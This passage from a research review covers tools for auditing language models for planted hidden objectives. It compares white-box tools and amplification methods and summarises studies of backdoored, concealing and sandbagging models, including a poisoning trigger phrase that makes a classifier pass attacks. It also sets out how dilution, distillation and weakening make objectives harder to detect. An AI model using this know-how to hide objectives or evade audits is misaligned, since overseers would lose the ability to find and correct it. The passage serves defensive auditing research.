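Szablewski and colleagues compared four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens works like the logit lens but corrects for the way a model's internal representations change from layer to layer. For activation oracles and steering, an investigator that did not know the behaviour had to name it from the tool's output. For the two lenses, a judge that already knew the behaviour picked out the relevant words, so those scores measure how readable the behaviour is rather than how often an auditor would find it.

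OLMo's submarine models give the clearest comparison because their expression rates are high and similar. The table shows the share of probability the logit lens assigned to words related to the behaviour when applied to the difference between each model and an earlier version.

| Training method | Expression rate | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
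| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the behaviour is 20 times as readable in the model trained only on demonstrations as in the integrated model. The integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often, so imperfect matching of the behaviour's strength cannot explain the gap. One layer earlier, however, the demonstration-trained model has the lowest score of the five models. The published comparisons use each model's best layer, but an auditor who did not know the behaviour would have no sure way to pick that layer.

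The training methods also ranked differently from one behaviour to another. Integrated training ranked most consistently, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on every behaviour and both base models, but the logit lens worked fairly well on the integrated Italian-food model.

Changing the base model sometimes changed the order too. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food, substantially different ones for cakes, and a mixture for submarines. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the submarine models on newly generated conversations instead of rewritten examples from existing datasets. The expression rates stayed similar, but the logit lens and steering generally revealed less.

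Training on the cake data in three random orders gave similar scores for nearly every method, so the order of the examples probably does not explain the gaps between methods. However, this test covered only the cake behaviour, on which the tools generally scored poorly. Scores near zero cannot vary much, so the test would be more convincing on the submarine models.

Differences in general ability may explain some of the gaps. When Wang and colleagues retested 19 of these models, the logit lens revealed more in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

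### Distillation makes behaviours harder to read

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. Szablewski and colleagues prompted each trained model on its topic, then trained a clean copy of the other base model on the answers, so OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa. Using different base models prevents subliminal learning, in which a student acquires its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The researchers stopped training each student when its expression rate matched its teacher's.

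Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students of such models. The average fell for every behaviour and both base models, by between 5 and 55 percentage points. Szablewski and colleagues ran the other three tools on a selection of students and found similar trends.

How the teacher had learned the behaviour still mattered. Accuracy averaged 28.9% for students of demonstration-trained teachers, 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers. All the students learned by the same method, though learning rate and training length varied. None shared a base model with its teacher, so a teacher could influence its students only through the text of its answers. Those answers must therefore have differed in ways that the expression rate does not measure, perhaps in how forced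 or emphatic the behaviour was.

Some of the apparent effect of training method on a model's internals is probably due to behavioural differences that the matching missed. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that equal expression rates do not remove every such difference. A graded game could reduce the problem by also matching severity, as the ladder's checks require.

Distillation also takes little compute. Integrated training took about four hours on four H100 chips, while a separate round of training took about half an hour on a single A100, an older and slower chip. Students of models trained in a separate round of DPO were at least as hard for activation oracles as the integrated models were. The oracles scored 6.0% on the students and 10.8% on the integrated models.

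Distillation does not make an objective harder to find by every method. As described earlier, students of AuditBench models confessed more readily than their teachers when the auditor questioned them directly. Those students had the same base model as their teachers. In the present experiment the base models differed, and the tools read activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Distillation could plausibly make an objective easier to find by questioning the model but harder to find by reading its activations.

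### The missing comparison

None of this shows how the tools respond to strength, because the expression rate differed only between behaviours. The more frequent behaviours seemed easier to read. In OLMo, the rates were about 75–81% for submarines, 23–31% for cakes and 9–15% for Italian food.

But a fixation on submarines involves a single concept with a small vocabulary, so a tool that lists words can detect it easily. The cake behaviour consists of eight facts about temperatures, ingredients and cooling, and the Italian-food behaviour is a preference among many dishes. The submarine fixation might be just as easy to detect if the models mentioned submarines in only 15% of their answers.

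The study implies that a future detection curve cannot combine models trained by different methods, because a tool's reading can vary 20-fold between models with the same expression rate. A weak document-trained model and a strong DPO-trained model would differ in both strength and training method, and nobody could tell which difference the tool had responded to.

### Why do studies of dilution disagree?

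In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 passages through a model before and after training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They used these averages to produce lists of related words and to steer the model. An agent that had the results and could ask the model five questions identified at least the general topic of training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences did so for 39%.

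They suspect the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by always leaning slightly towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activations that lay along the shift with the original model's values. In all three models tested, predictions of the training documents got worse. In two of the three, predictions of ordinary web text improved, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting.

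Unrelated training data should then weaken the shift, because a constant bias towards cakes no longer helps. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even the smallest addition substantially reduced the trace. When the two kinds of document were mixed in equal numbers, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic.

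Szablewski and colleagues also tested unrelated data in equal amounts and found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, the unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it essentially unchanged in four. For the student models, it lowered accuracy by 17 points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations and raised it by 10 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

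Minder and colleagues fixed the number of documents, and the model's belief in the false facts weakened as they added other data. Szablewski and colleagues instead fixed the expression rate and let the number of examples of the behaviour vary. Their mixed DPO version of the OLMo cake model, for example, needed about 2.5 times as many examples as the unmixed one. Some of the trace in Minder and colleagues' study may therefore have disappeared because the planted belief was weaker. This cannot be the full explanation, because two of the three models lost much of the trace with only a modest loss of belief.

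The amount of training also differed. OLMo's unmixed cake model was trained on 960 documents, about one fortieth of the number that Minder and colleagues used for a similar set of false facts. If the trace comes from overfitting, shorter training may leave less of it for dilution to remove. Minder and colleagues found that fewer documents produced a weaker trace and weaker belief. The unrelated data in the Szablewski study may also have been less varied than intended, because about 36% of the dataset that supplied most of it consisted of duplicates.

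Results also depend on the tool. *Diff Mining* compared the activation-difference method with its own method, which compares word predictions, on models whose training data was mixed with up to twice as much unrelated data. The word-prediction method revealed more relevant words at every ratio and gave an agent better results. In the Szablewski study, the logit lens is the tool closest to the method of Minder and colleagues, and its valid comparisons leaned moderately towards lower scores after mixing. The clearest conflict is with the activation oracles, which read activations differently.

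*Pando* (2026), the source of the car-buying models that Wang and colleagues retrained, reports a case where dilution hardly mattered. An agent used a gradient-based tool, which traces how parts of the input affect the output, to work out each model's hidden rule and then predict its decisions. Its accuracy was 87.6% when the training data was undiluted. Adding one unrelated example for every four task examples gave 86.3% or 87.0%, depending on the kind of data. This is consistent with the overfitting account, since the tool measures the effect of facts such as the car's year and does not depend on a constant lean towards one topic.

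An experiment could separate these explanations by training three versions of the same behaviour. The first would use no unrelated data. The second would use the same number of behaviour examples mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The third would use the same mixture as the second, but with enough extra training that the behaviour appeared as often as in the first. If the trace returned in the third version, dilution would mainly work by weakening the behaviour. If the trace stayed faint, dilution would be hiding a behaviour that was as strong as in the first version.

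### Why a clean earlier version helps so much

A model's activations mostly reflect the text it is processing. When an auditor runs the same text through an earlier version of the model and subtracts those activations, most of the text's contribution cancels out. Averaging the differences over thousands of texts removes much of the rest, leaving mostly the effect of the training between the two versions.

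Comparing a trained model's activations with a reference model's can help a great deal. For the submarine model trained only on demonstrations, the logit lens gave relevant words 68.7% of its probability at the last layer when it read the difference between the two, but about 0.001% when it read the trained model's activations alone. The comparison also reveals differences between training methods. Activation oracles' scores varied widely across the Italian-food models when the oracles read differences, but were roughly equal when they did not.

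The reference model can be an earlier version than the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues compared models carrying false facts with much earlier versions that had not yet been trained to hold conversations, so the difference also included all of the conversation training. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly. When they examined ordinary conversation training separately, it left little or no readable trace, so a narrow planted topic stands out against it, but an objective that a model acquired gradually from varied data might not.

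For a graded game, the choice of reference could decide whether strength matters at all. Suppose the red team scales an adapter by q, and the shift in activations shrinks roughly in proportion, from δ to qδ. The logit lens rescales its input to a standard size before converting it into words, so

normalise(qδ) ≈ normalise(δ)

The steering method and word lists of Minder and colleagues also rescale the difference. If the reference is the exact model the red team started from, these tools might therefore read a very weak objective almost as well as a strong one. With an older reference, the difference is closer to u + qδ, where u is the effect of all the other training. As q falls, u dominates and the planted topic should fade. This prediction is based on how the tools work, and nobody has tested it on a scaled hidden objective. It suggests that the referee should use both an exact and an older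 reference.

Newer tools still depend on the original model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that estimates how the shift in activations would affect the model's final layer. It still subtracts the original model's activations, and it also uses the original model to make the estimate.

A reference model that already has the behaviour can be worse than an old one. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to the Szablewski study. An activation oracle is a modified copy of a model, usually a clean one. They built one oracle from a model with the Italian-food preference and another from a model with the submarine behaviour, then used both to examine the other models in the collection. The Italian-food oracle consistently under-detected the preference for Italian food, but it found the submarine behaviour about as well as an oracle built from a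 clean model. The submarine oracle showed the opposite pattern. Both results held whether the oracles read activation differences or raw activations.

Fornasiere and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models trained to keep a secret word. They tentatively suggest that an oracle learns to describe what changes from one text to the next. If a preference for Italian food is present throughout the oracle's training and no correct answer mentions it, the oracle would learn to ignore it.

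A developer auditing its own model could have this problem without knowing it. If an objective appeared during the earliest stage of training, every available reference might contain it, and so would any oracle built from those references. The experiment covers the worst case, in which the oracle's own model fully expresses the behaviour. Fornasiere and colleagues propose testing different strengths next, and a graded ladder would provide the models. The blue team could build an oracle from each rung, examine the top rung with each oracle, and measure how strongly a reference can express the objective before the oracle fails to detect it.

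### What to cross with strength

A graded game should train every strength by at least two methods and in at least two base models. With five strengths, that makes 20 models before any repeats, and each of the four combinations of method and base model needs its own blank models. If the budget allows only 12, training three strengths in all four combinations would probably be more useful than training more strengths in just one. Using one combination could give a precise detection limit, but only for that combination.

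The two methods should differ as much as possible. DPO on top of a finished model is a sensible choice for the first, because the red team can scale the adapter. The second could be integrated training or distillation. Integrated training is more realistic but requires a base model with public training data, such as OLMo. Distillation takes less compute and works with any base model, but the student is trained only on its teacher's answers. A student of the reward-bias model might learn to add chocolate and decimal places without learning anything about reward models, so it would have to pass the held-out test before anyone could say it has the same objective at a different strength.

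The referee should match strengths by excess rate within each base model. Before any training, Gemma mentioned submarines 15.2% of the time and OLMo 20.7%. A raw target of 20% would mean training Gemma to mention submarines more often and OLMo to mention them slightly less.

The referee should then report a separate detection limit for each combination. Suppose activation oracles reach 80% reliability at an excess rate of 10% on DPO-trained models and 40% on distilled ones. An average of 25% would describe neither group, and a developer who did not know how a real objective had arisen could rely only on the 40% figure. One tool might also be better on DPO-trained models and another on distilled ones. AuditBench's white-box tools helped the agent on the easiest group of models and hindered it on harder ones, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

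## Which techniques should fail first, and can a weak signal be amplified?

If a red team weakens one objective step by step, some auditing techniques should stop working before others. No experiment has established the order for a hidden objective. For a scaled adapter, a short calculation predicts that ordinary prompting will fail well before techniques that compare the model's internals with those of the original.

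### A prediction for scaled adapters

A language model gives every possible next word an output score, or logit. The difference between two words' scores determines the logarithm of the odds of one against the other. Suppose that scaling an adapter by q moves every score a fraction q of the way from its original value to its fully trained value. The logarithm of the odds moves the same fraction of the way, so

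odds(q) = odds₀^(1−q) × odds₁^q

Here odds₀ are the odds of the planted behaviour in the original model and odds₁ are the odds at full strength. Suppose the odds are one in a million in the original model and even in the trained one. Training has then multiplied the odds by a million, and halving the adapter's strength divides them by a thousand, which leaves odds of one in a thousand.

| Adapter scale q | Odds of the behaviour | Responses for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Internal difference that remains |
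|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1 to 32 | 97 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 to 32,000 | 95,000 | 25% |

At q = 0.25, an auditor who prompts the model needs 19,000 times as many responses as at full strength. An auditor who averages internal differences over many texts needs only about 16 times as many texts, because the signal is still a quarter as large.

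A behaviour that appears once in 32,000 relevant requests can still matter, because a model that answers a million such requests a day would show it about 30 times a day.

In the five-rung ladder proposed earlier, suppose the original model shows a bias one time in a million and the top rung shows it 80% of the time. By the formula, the bottom rung, which shows it 5% of the time, then lies at about q = 0.72. Expression falls sixteenfold from the top rung to the bottom, but the internal difference falls by only a little more than a quarter. White-box tools might therefore work equally well on all five rungs, and the red team would need models with a much weaker bias to find the tools' limits.

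### Where the formula breaks down

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, derive the same straight line for a slightly different method. They mix the output scores of two models directly, which makes the formula exact for any two candidate next words. The formula may not hold for whole responses, because a response can show a behaviour in several ways, each with its own odds, and each word the model writes changes the context for the next.

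The measurements still give the formula some support. The logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly with the mixture until failures became common. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

Scaling an adapter changes the weights, but the scores may not change in proportion. The scaled medical models of Wang and colleagues suggest that they do not near full strength. The original model showed gender bias in 4.4% of its answers. If training raised that to 75%, the formula predicts about 36% at q = 0.6, but the bias at that strength was barely weaker than at full strength.

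One possible explanation is that the odds vary between questions. If a bias is almost certain to appear on three quarters of the questions and absent from the rest, its average rate of expression stays near 75% until the almost certain cases weaken. The rate would then drop steeply, at a lower q than the formula predicts. Prompting could still fail before internal comparisons, but each technique would fail at a lower q than predicted.

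How often a bias appears after scaling also depends on its original rate. At q = 0.5, a bias that rose from one in a million to 50% should appear in 0.1% of responses, but one that rose from 5% to 50% should still appear in 19%. Scaling a model with 46 reinforced biases could therefore nearly eliminate some of them while leaving others easy to see.

An auditor's settings can make the failure even more abrupt. Many audits always take the model's most likely next word instead of sampling. If the behaviour depends on one choice between two words, it disappears from those audits as soon as its probability falls below 50%.

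Other ways of varying the objective's strength could make the techniques fail in a different order. Diluting the training data can weaken the trace in the activations more than the behaviour, so activation comparisons could fail while prompting still works. Stronger concealment training should make questioning fail first and leave the behaviour visible. A narrower trigger makes the behaviour harder to find by prompting, even if the model shows it every time the trigger appears.

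### How each technique would fail

The table applies this reasoning to a model whose adapter the red team scales down. Apart from the first column, its contents are predictions.

| Technique | What its signal depends on | Likely failure as q falls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | Whether the model can describe its objective and has not learned to deny it | Little change if concealment is equally strong at every q, because the technique rarely works at any strength |
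| Broad prompting | The expression rate, and the share of prompts that are relevant | Sudden |
| Persona sampling | The odds that the model reveals the objective when writing as someone else | Sudden if the red team scales down the model's knowledge of the objective, otherwise little change |
| Probes | The size of a known pattern in the activations, compared with its normal variation | Gradual |
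| Sparse autoencoders | Whether a relevant feature becomes active and ranks high enough for the auditor to notice | Sudden for one feature, gradual across many |
| Activation differences | The size of the shift compared with the effects of other training | Very late with the exact original as reference, gradual with an older one |
| Weight statistics | The size of the weight change compared with the variation among blank models | Gradual, until that variation hides it |

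Prompting fails suddenly as q falls, but gradually as the expression rate falls. The choice of scale affects how steep a detection curve looks, but not which technique fails first.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in activations, such as one associated with deception. If the pattern halves in size, the probe's score moves closer to the scores of ordinary text. The auditor can compensate by averaging over more texts, but only if the probe measures the right pattern. A probe built to detect deception, for example, may never respond to a preference for chocolate.

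Sparse autoencoders usually treat a feature as inactive below some cut-off, so a weak signal can vanish from the output instead of shrinking. Auditors also tend to read only the most active features. The feature linked to reward-model biases in the rebuilt 2025 model was among the top 20, and a modest loss of activation could push it off that list long before it disappeared.

### Weight statistics at different training doses

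One experiment, reported in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), varied the number of poisoned training examples in small steps and examined both behaviour and weights. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as attacks or harmless, using 546 ordinary examples and up to 50 poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, an attack followed the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and carried the label "benign". An adapter that learns this backdoor classifies attacks as benign whenever the phrase appears.

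The behaviour appeared abruptly as the number of poisoned examples increased. With ten or fewer, the phrase let through at most 1.7% of attacks, the same as in a clean adapter. It let through 31% on average with 15 examples and 94% with 24, and with 25 the attack was reliable. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, so a standard test of the classifier would not have revealed the backdoor.

Lelle also measured how far training had moved each of the adapter's 196 weight matrices. For the change BA in a matrix, the measure is

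‖BA‖ / √(input size × output size)

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The detection statistic is the standard deviation of this measure across the matrices. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) for four clean adapters and was higher for every poisoned one. The single adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, although none of them had a working backdoor.

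This agrees with the prediction that an internal trace can outlast visible behaviour, but it's not clear that a referee should count those three as successful detections. The statistic also did not track strength well. Adapters with 15 poisoned examples averaged 1.079, less than the single adapter with 10. With only four clean adapters, seeing no false alarms is compatible with a real false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

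In the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the order reversed. The same statistic ranged from 0.578 to 0.632 for clean adapters and from 0.573 to 0.642 for poisoned ones. A randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 64% of the time, compared with 100% for the smaller model. The adapter's random starting values affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. The backdoor took fewer examples to learn, reaching an average success rate of 26% with five and 85% with ten.

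Lelle's behavioural test put candidate phrases in front of attacks and checked whether any changed the verdict unusually often. With a threshold set on the smaller model, it correctly classified all seven 7B adapters tested, including one with five poisoned examples. But the test depends on the choice of phrases. When Lelle removed every phrase that mentioned an RFC, each of the test's two statistics missed four or five of 30 poisoned small adapters. The missed adapters all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and the weight statistic caught every one.

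Scaling an adapter would make weight statistics harder to use in a graded game. The most heavily poisoned small adapter scored 1.133. Scaling it by 0.9 would reduce its score to 1.020, below every clean adapter. An auditor who flagged only high scores would miss it, and one who flagged unusual scores in either direction would catch it because of the scaling, regardless of what it had learned. The red team therefore has to scale the blank models' adapters too. It also has to give them the same rank as the planted models' adapters, because the threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

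### Sorting text by perplexity

Several methods try to make a weak signal easier to find. Perplexity differencing begins with a large amount of text written by the suspect model and selects the parts that another model finds most surprising. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word given the words before it)

The auditor takes about 10,000 fragments of ordinary text, each three tokens long, and has the suspect model continue them for up to 100 tokens. The auditor then calculates each continuation's perplexity under the suspect model and under a reference model, and reads the ones with the largest difference, which are much more probable under the suspect model than under the reference.

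The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top-ranked texts revealed something about the planted behaviour, even when that behaviour was supposed to require a trigger. On AuditBench, an investigator agent that could read these texts succeeded in 73% of audits on average, more than with any of AuditBench's own tools. Using an unrelated model from another family as the reference worked nearly as well as using the original, so an outside auditor could use the method too.

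The technique failed on models trained to underperform deliberately. For one of these models, the top texts instead revealed a preference for double negatives that the red team had added as a distraction. For a model that assumes its user is female, none of the top 100 texts gave a clear signal. A model with a hidden preference for cats produced only one revealing text.

Perplexity differencing makes leaks easier to find, but it doesn't make the model leak more. Good ranking can bring one revealing continuation in 10,000 to the top, but it can't help if none of them mentions the objective. An auditor who collects 10,000 continuations has a 95% chance of getting at least one that reveals the objective if about one in 3,300 does. The developers also used the model's most likely continuation each time, so the leaks might disappear abruptly as the adapter is scaled down.

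A high success rate may also reflect how the red team trained the model more than the auditor's ability to find a real objective. Leaks from synthetic documents, like those about PRISM-4, could let perplexity differencing perform equally well at every strength of the planted objective without detecting the behaviour itself.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

Another approach makes the behaviour itself more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* addresses behaviours that are too rare for standard evaluations to catch before release. At each word, the auditor runs the suspect model and an earlier version, then exaggerates the difference between their scores:

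amplified scores = original + a × (suspect − original)

Setting a = 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values exaggerate whatever training changed. Under the scaling formula, amplifying an adapter scaled by q by a factor of a has the same effect as scaling the original adapter by aq. At q = 0.25, setting a = 4 would restore the even odds of the full-strength model, and the auditor would need five responses instead of 95,000. The auditor doesn't know q but can try several values of a.

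This calculation overstates how well amplification would work against most weak objectives. Amplifying a scaled-down adapter recovers the original strong one, and an auditor with both sets of weights can do the same by multiplying the weight change. If the objective is weak because the model saw few examples, there may be no strong version to recover, and amplification would also exaggerate everything else the training changed. The proposed ladder's second set of rungs, which the red team weakens by training for fewer steps, would show how much this matters.

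Too much amplification also makes text incoherent, and *Diff Mining* notes that an auditor may need that much to bring up relevant words that start far down the list of likely next words. The paper's own method runs both models on the same existing passages instead of generating text, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears on these lists. The paper recommends using the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages.

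Multiplying every score difference by q does not change which differences are largest. If the reference is the exact original, this method, like the logit lens, should therefore return almost the same words at q = 0.25 as at q = 1. At small enough q, rounding errors in the models' calculations would hide the differences. Of the methods covered here, this method is most likely to keep working as q shrinks, although nobody has tested this.

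On the rebuilt reward-bias model, the method found words related to about a third of the 52 biases. In ordinary web text, "chocolate" was among the most strengthened tokens at about one position in eight. Other passages brought out other biases. A multilingual collection produced words for colours, which matches a held-out bias about Spanish answers, and school maths problems produced "odds".

A list like this may reflect the documents the model was trained on rather than its objective. The documents that describe the biases mention chocolate and Kotlin, so a model trained only on them would probably produce many of the same words. Isolating the objective requires a comparison with that documents-only model, which may not exist in a real audit.

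### Keeping only the main direction of change

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests amplified decoding on AuditBench alongside a method that simplifies the weight change. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has a size σ and a direction defined by the vectors u and v. Truncation keeps only the first part. This may make the planted behaviour easier to see, if that behaviour lies mostly in the main direction. Concealment might lie partly in the discarded directions, which would help explain why the method works, but this is speculation.

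Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models, but it performed close to the baseline on models trained with example conversations. Amplified decoding performed as well as truncation. It also worked when the auditors replaced the original model with a reference that had a safety prompt.

Lelle found little sign of a dominant direction when comparing poisoned adapters with clean ones. Statistics that measured how concentrated the changes were did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. A behaviour can still lie in the main direction of a poisoned adapter without making its changes more concentrated than a clean adapter's. Lelle's adapters had also learned an ordinary classification task, which could account for much of the main direction.

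Scaling by q shrinks every singular value σ by the same factor and leaves the directions unchanged. Truncation should therefore find the same direction at any strength, but the auditor would have to scale up the remaining component before the behaviour became visible. The proposed ladder makes this harder because it scales only the preference adapter and keeps the document adapter at full strength. On the lower rungs, the main direction of the combined change would probably come from the document adapter.

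### Estimating rates too low to count

When a referee knows exactly what behaviour to look for, amplification can also help estimate how rare it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. The investigator creates an unsafe version of the model, collects harmful responses from it, and weights each one by how much less likely the real model is to write it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000.

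The weights can mislead if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real model. Suppose the real model rarely insults users, and usually calls them buffoons when it does. If the unsafe version's only insult is "numbskull", its responses provide almost no information about "buffoon", the real model's more common insult.

Reichherzer and colleagues developed an alternative that extrapolates from the amplified model. In their main example, a programming model should compare two secret codes in a way that always takes the same time, because a simpler comparison can leak information about the secret. Neither the original model nor the version they had trained to be safer usually failed even once in 2,000 responses. When they reversed and exaggerated the effect of the safety training, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or about 12%.

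They then needed to know how fast the failure rate falls as amplification decreases. For each failing response, both models' word probabilities show how quickly that response becomes less likely. The average over all the failures gives the slope, and the estimate is

P(target) = P(amplified) × exp[slope × (target setting − amplified setting)]

Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, some as low as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate when failures took a single form. When amplification missed the relevant kinds of failure, its estimates could be far off. In one test it put the rate at about 1% of its true value, while extrapolation was 31% too high. Extrapolation also made large errors, including one estimate that was five times too high and another that was about an eighth of the true rate.

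A blue team could not use either method until it had a suspicion to test, because both need a rule for recognising the failure. Neither method can show whether a rare response reflects a weak objective or an ordinary mistake.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

A model that already has a hidden behaviour may learn to show it openly faster than a model that does not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, from November 2026, turns this idea into a test. The auditor guesses a behaviour, writes blatant examples of it, and trains the suspect model on them while allowing only a small random share of the trainable parameters to change. The score compares the result with unrestricted training:

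recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

The method works only if the auditor trains a limited share of the model's parameters. If the share is too small, neither a suspect nor a clean model learns anything, and if the auditor trains all the parameters, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25% of the parameters.

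The researchers built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by ignoring a danger the user had mentioned, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten questioning techniques, including prefilling and third-person passages, revealed the hidden behaviour no more often in the misbehaving models than in their partners. After training on 450 examples, with only 5% of parameters free to change, every misbehaving model showed the hidden behaviour more strongly than its partner did.

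They also trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviours. Four models recovered nearly all of their own behaviour and much less of the other four behaviours. The fifth, which stops partway through long lists, relearned its own behaviour poorly.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely says that it has run code. A large automated search had found prompts that make it do this, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of parameters free, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false statements about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

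The researchers trained seven AuditBench models on examples of behaviour that was related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For the model opposed to AI regulation, the related behaviour was dismissing a company's internal safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. All seven models learned the related behaviour faster than the original Qwen3-14B did. An auditor may therefore need to guess only the topic of the hidden behaviour, though nobody knows how close the guess has to be. For the reward-bias model, training on examples of openly seeking a high score might work better than using 52 separate sets of examples.

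These were all strong behaviours. The five pairs showed theirs only when a narrow trigger appeared, and the AuditBench models had passed the 50% screen described earlier. If limited training raises the log-odds at a steady rate, a scaled model's head start over a clean one should shrink in proportion to q. The method would then fail gradually and could still work after prompting had failed. The researchers did not measure its false-alarm rate or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, so its detection limit is unknown even for strong behaviours.

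### Can fine-tuning erase the evidence?

The main objection to auditing by fine-tuning is that further training can remove the behaviour under investigation. One set of experiments used a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to obey instructions encoded in the user's prompt and to deny having done so. It obeyed them 81% of the time and confessed in fewer than 1% of cases. The experimenters then trained it to admit factual errors, a technique meant to encourage honesty in general. Confessions rose to 59%, but obedience to the hidden instructions fell to 8%, and the model also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

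Ordinary training also reduced obedience, which fell to about 8% after just 500 examples of ordinary instructions and answers. A model trained on documents to flatter did so in 22 of 25 answers before the honesty training and in none afterwards. A false belief that replaced something the model already knew lasted better, falling from 77% to 29% after ordinary training. Planted behaviours may be especially fragile when they are new to the model and of no use in the later training.

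Limited-parameter fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem, because it trains the model towards the suspected behaviour and measures how fast the model learns it. The results on the seven AuditBench models suggest that a model with the planted behaviour can keep its head start during this training. But training on a behaviour that wasn't planted could erase the one that was, so the auditor should start each test from a fresh copy of the suspect model. After any training meant to produce confessions, the auditor should also check that the model still shows the behaviour, and count confessions from blank models that received the same training.

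A method could distort its own detection curve if it erases weaker behaviours sooner than stronger ones. It might seem to fail at a 10% expression rate because it had removed the behaviour before measuring it.

### Tests at several strengths

Nobody has tested any of these methods on one hidden objective at several strengths. The closest experiments are those of Lelle and of Reichherzer and colleagues. Lelle used a simple backdoor that the model had not been trained to conceal. Reichherzer and colleagues tracked failure rates over several orders of magnitude, but they had defined the failures in advance.

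The adapters that Wang and colleagues released would allow an inexpensive first test of the predicted order. An experimenter could scale one adapter to five or six values of q and give each version to an investigator agent, once with ordinary prompting and once with a word-by-word comparison against the original. If prompting still worked after the comparison had stopped revealing the bias, the prediction would be wrong. The test would provide little evidence about concealment, because these models have biases rather than objectives and nobody trained them to hide anything.

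## How would the work of the red team, the blue team and the referee change?

The best-documented division of work in an auditing game is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the game with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless.

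### The sandbagging game

A red team of three or four people supplied five models and a set of tests. Some models sandbagged on at least one test, and the others were benign. A blue team of similar size had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%. Its evidence for each accusation also had to score at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

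The red team had to prove that its sandbaggers were sandbagging. Each one performed normally when its input contained a secret password, which showed that it still had the ability. It had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 questions. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from.

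The red team could also give any model a harmless odd habit as a decoy. It trained one benign model and one sandbagger to overuse double negatives, so the habit did not show which one was sandbagging.

The blue team could compare each suspect with a weaker model it knew to be benign. It could not compare the suspects with each other or try to work out which public models they came from.

| Round | Person-hours | Blue team's main methods | Models classified correctly |
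|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 | Reading transcripts, varying prompts | 4 of 5 |
| Final game, phase 1 | 160 | The same, plus probes for deception | 1 of 5 |
| Final game, phase 2 | 80 more | Training the models on correct answers | 2 of 5 |

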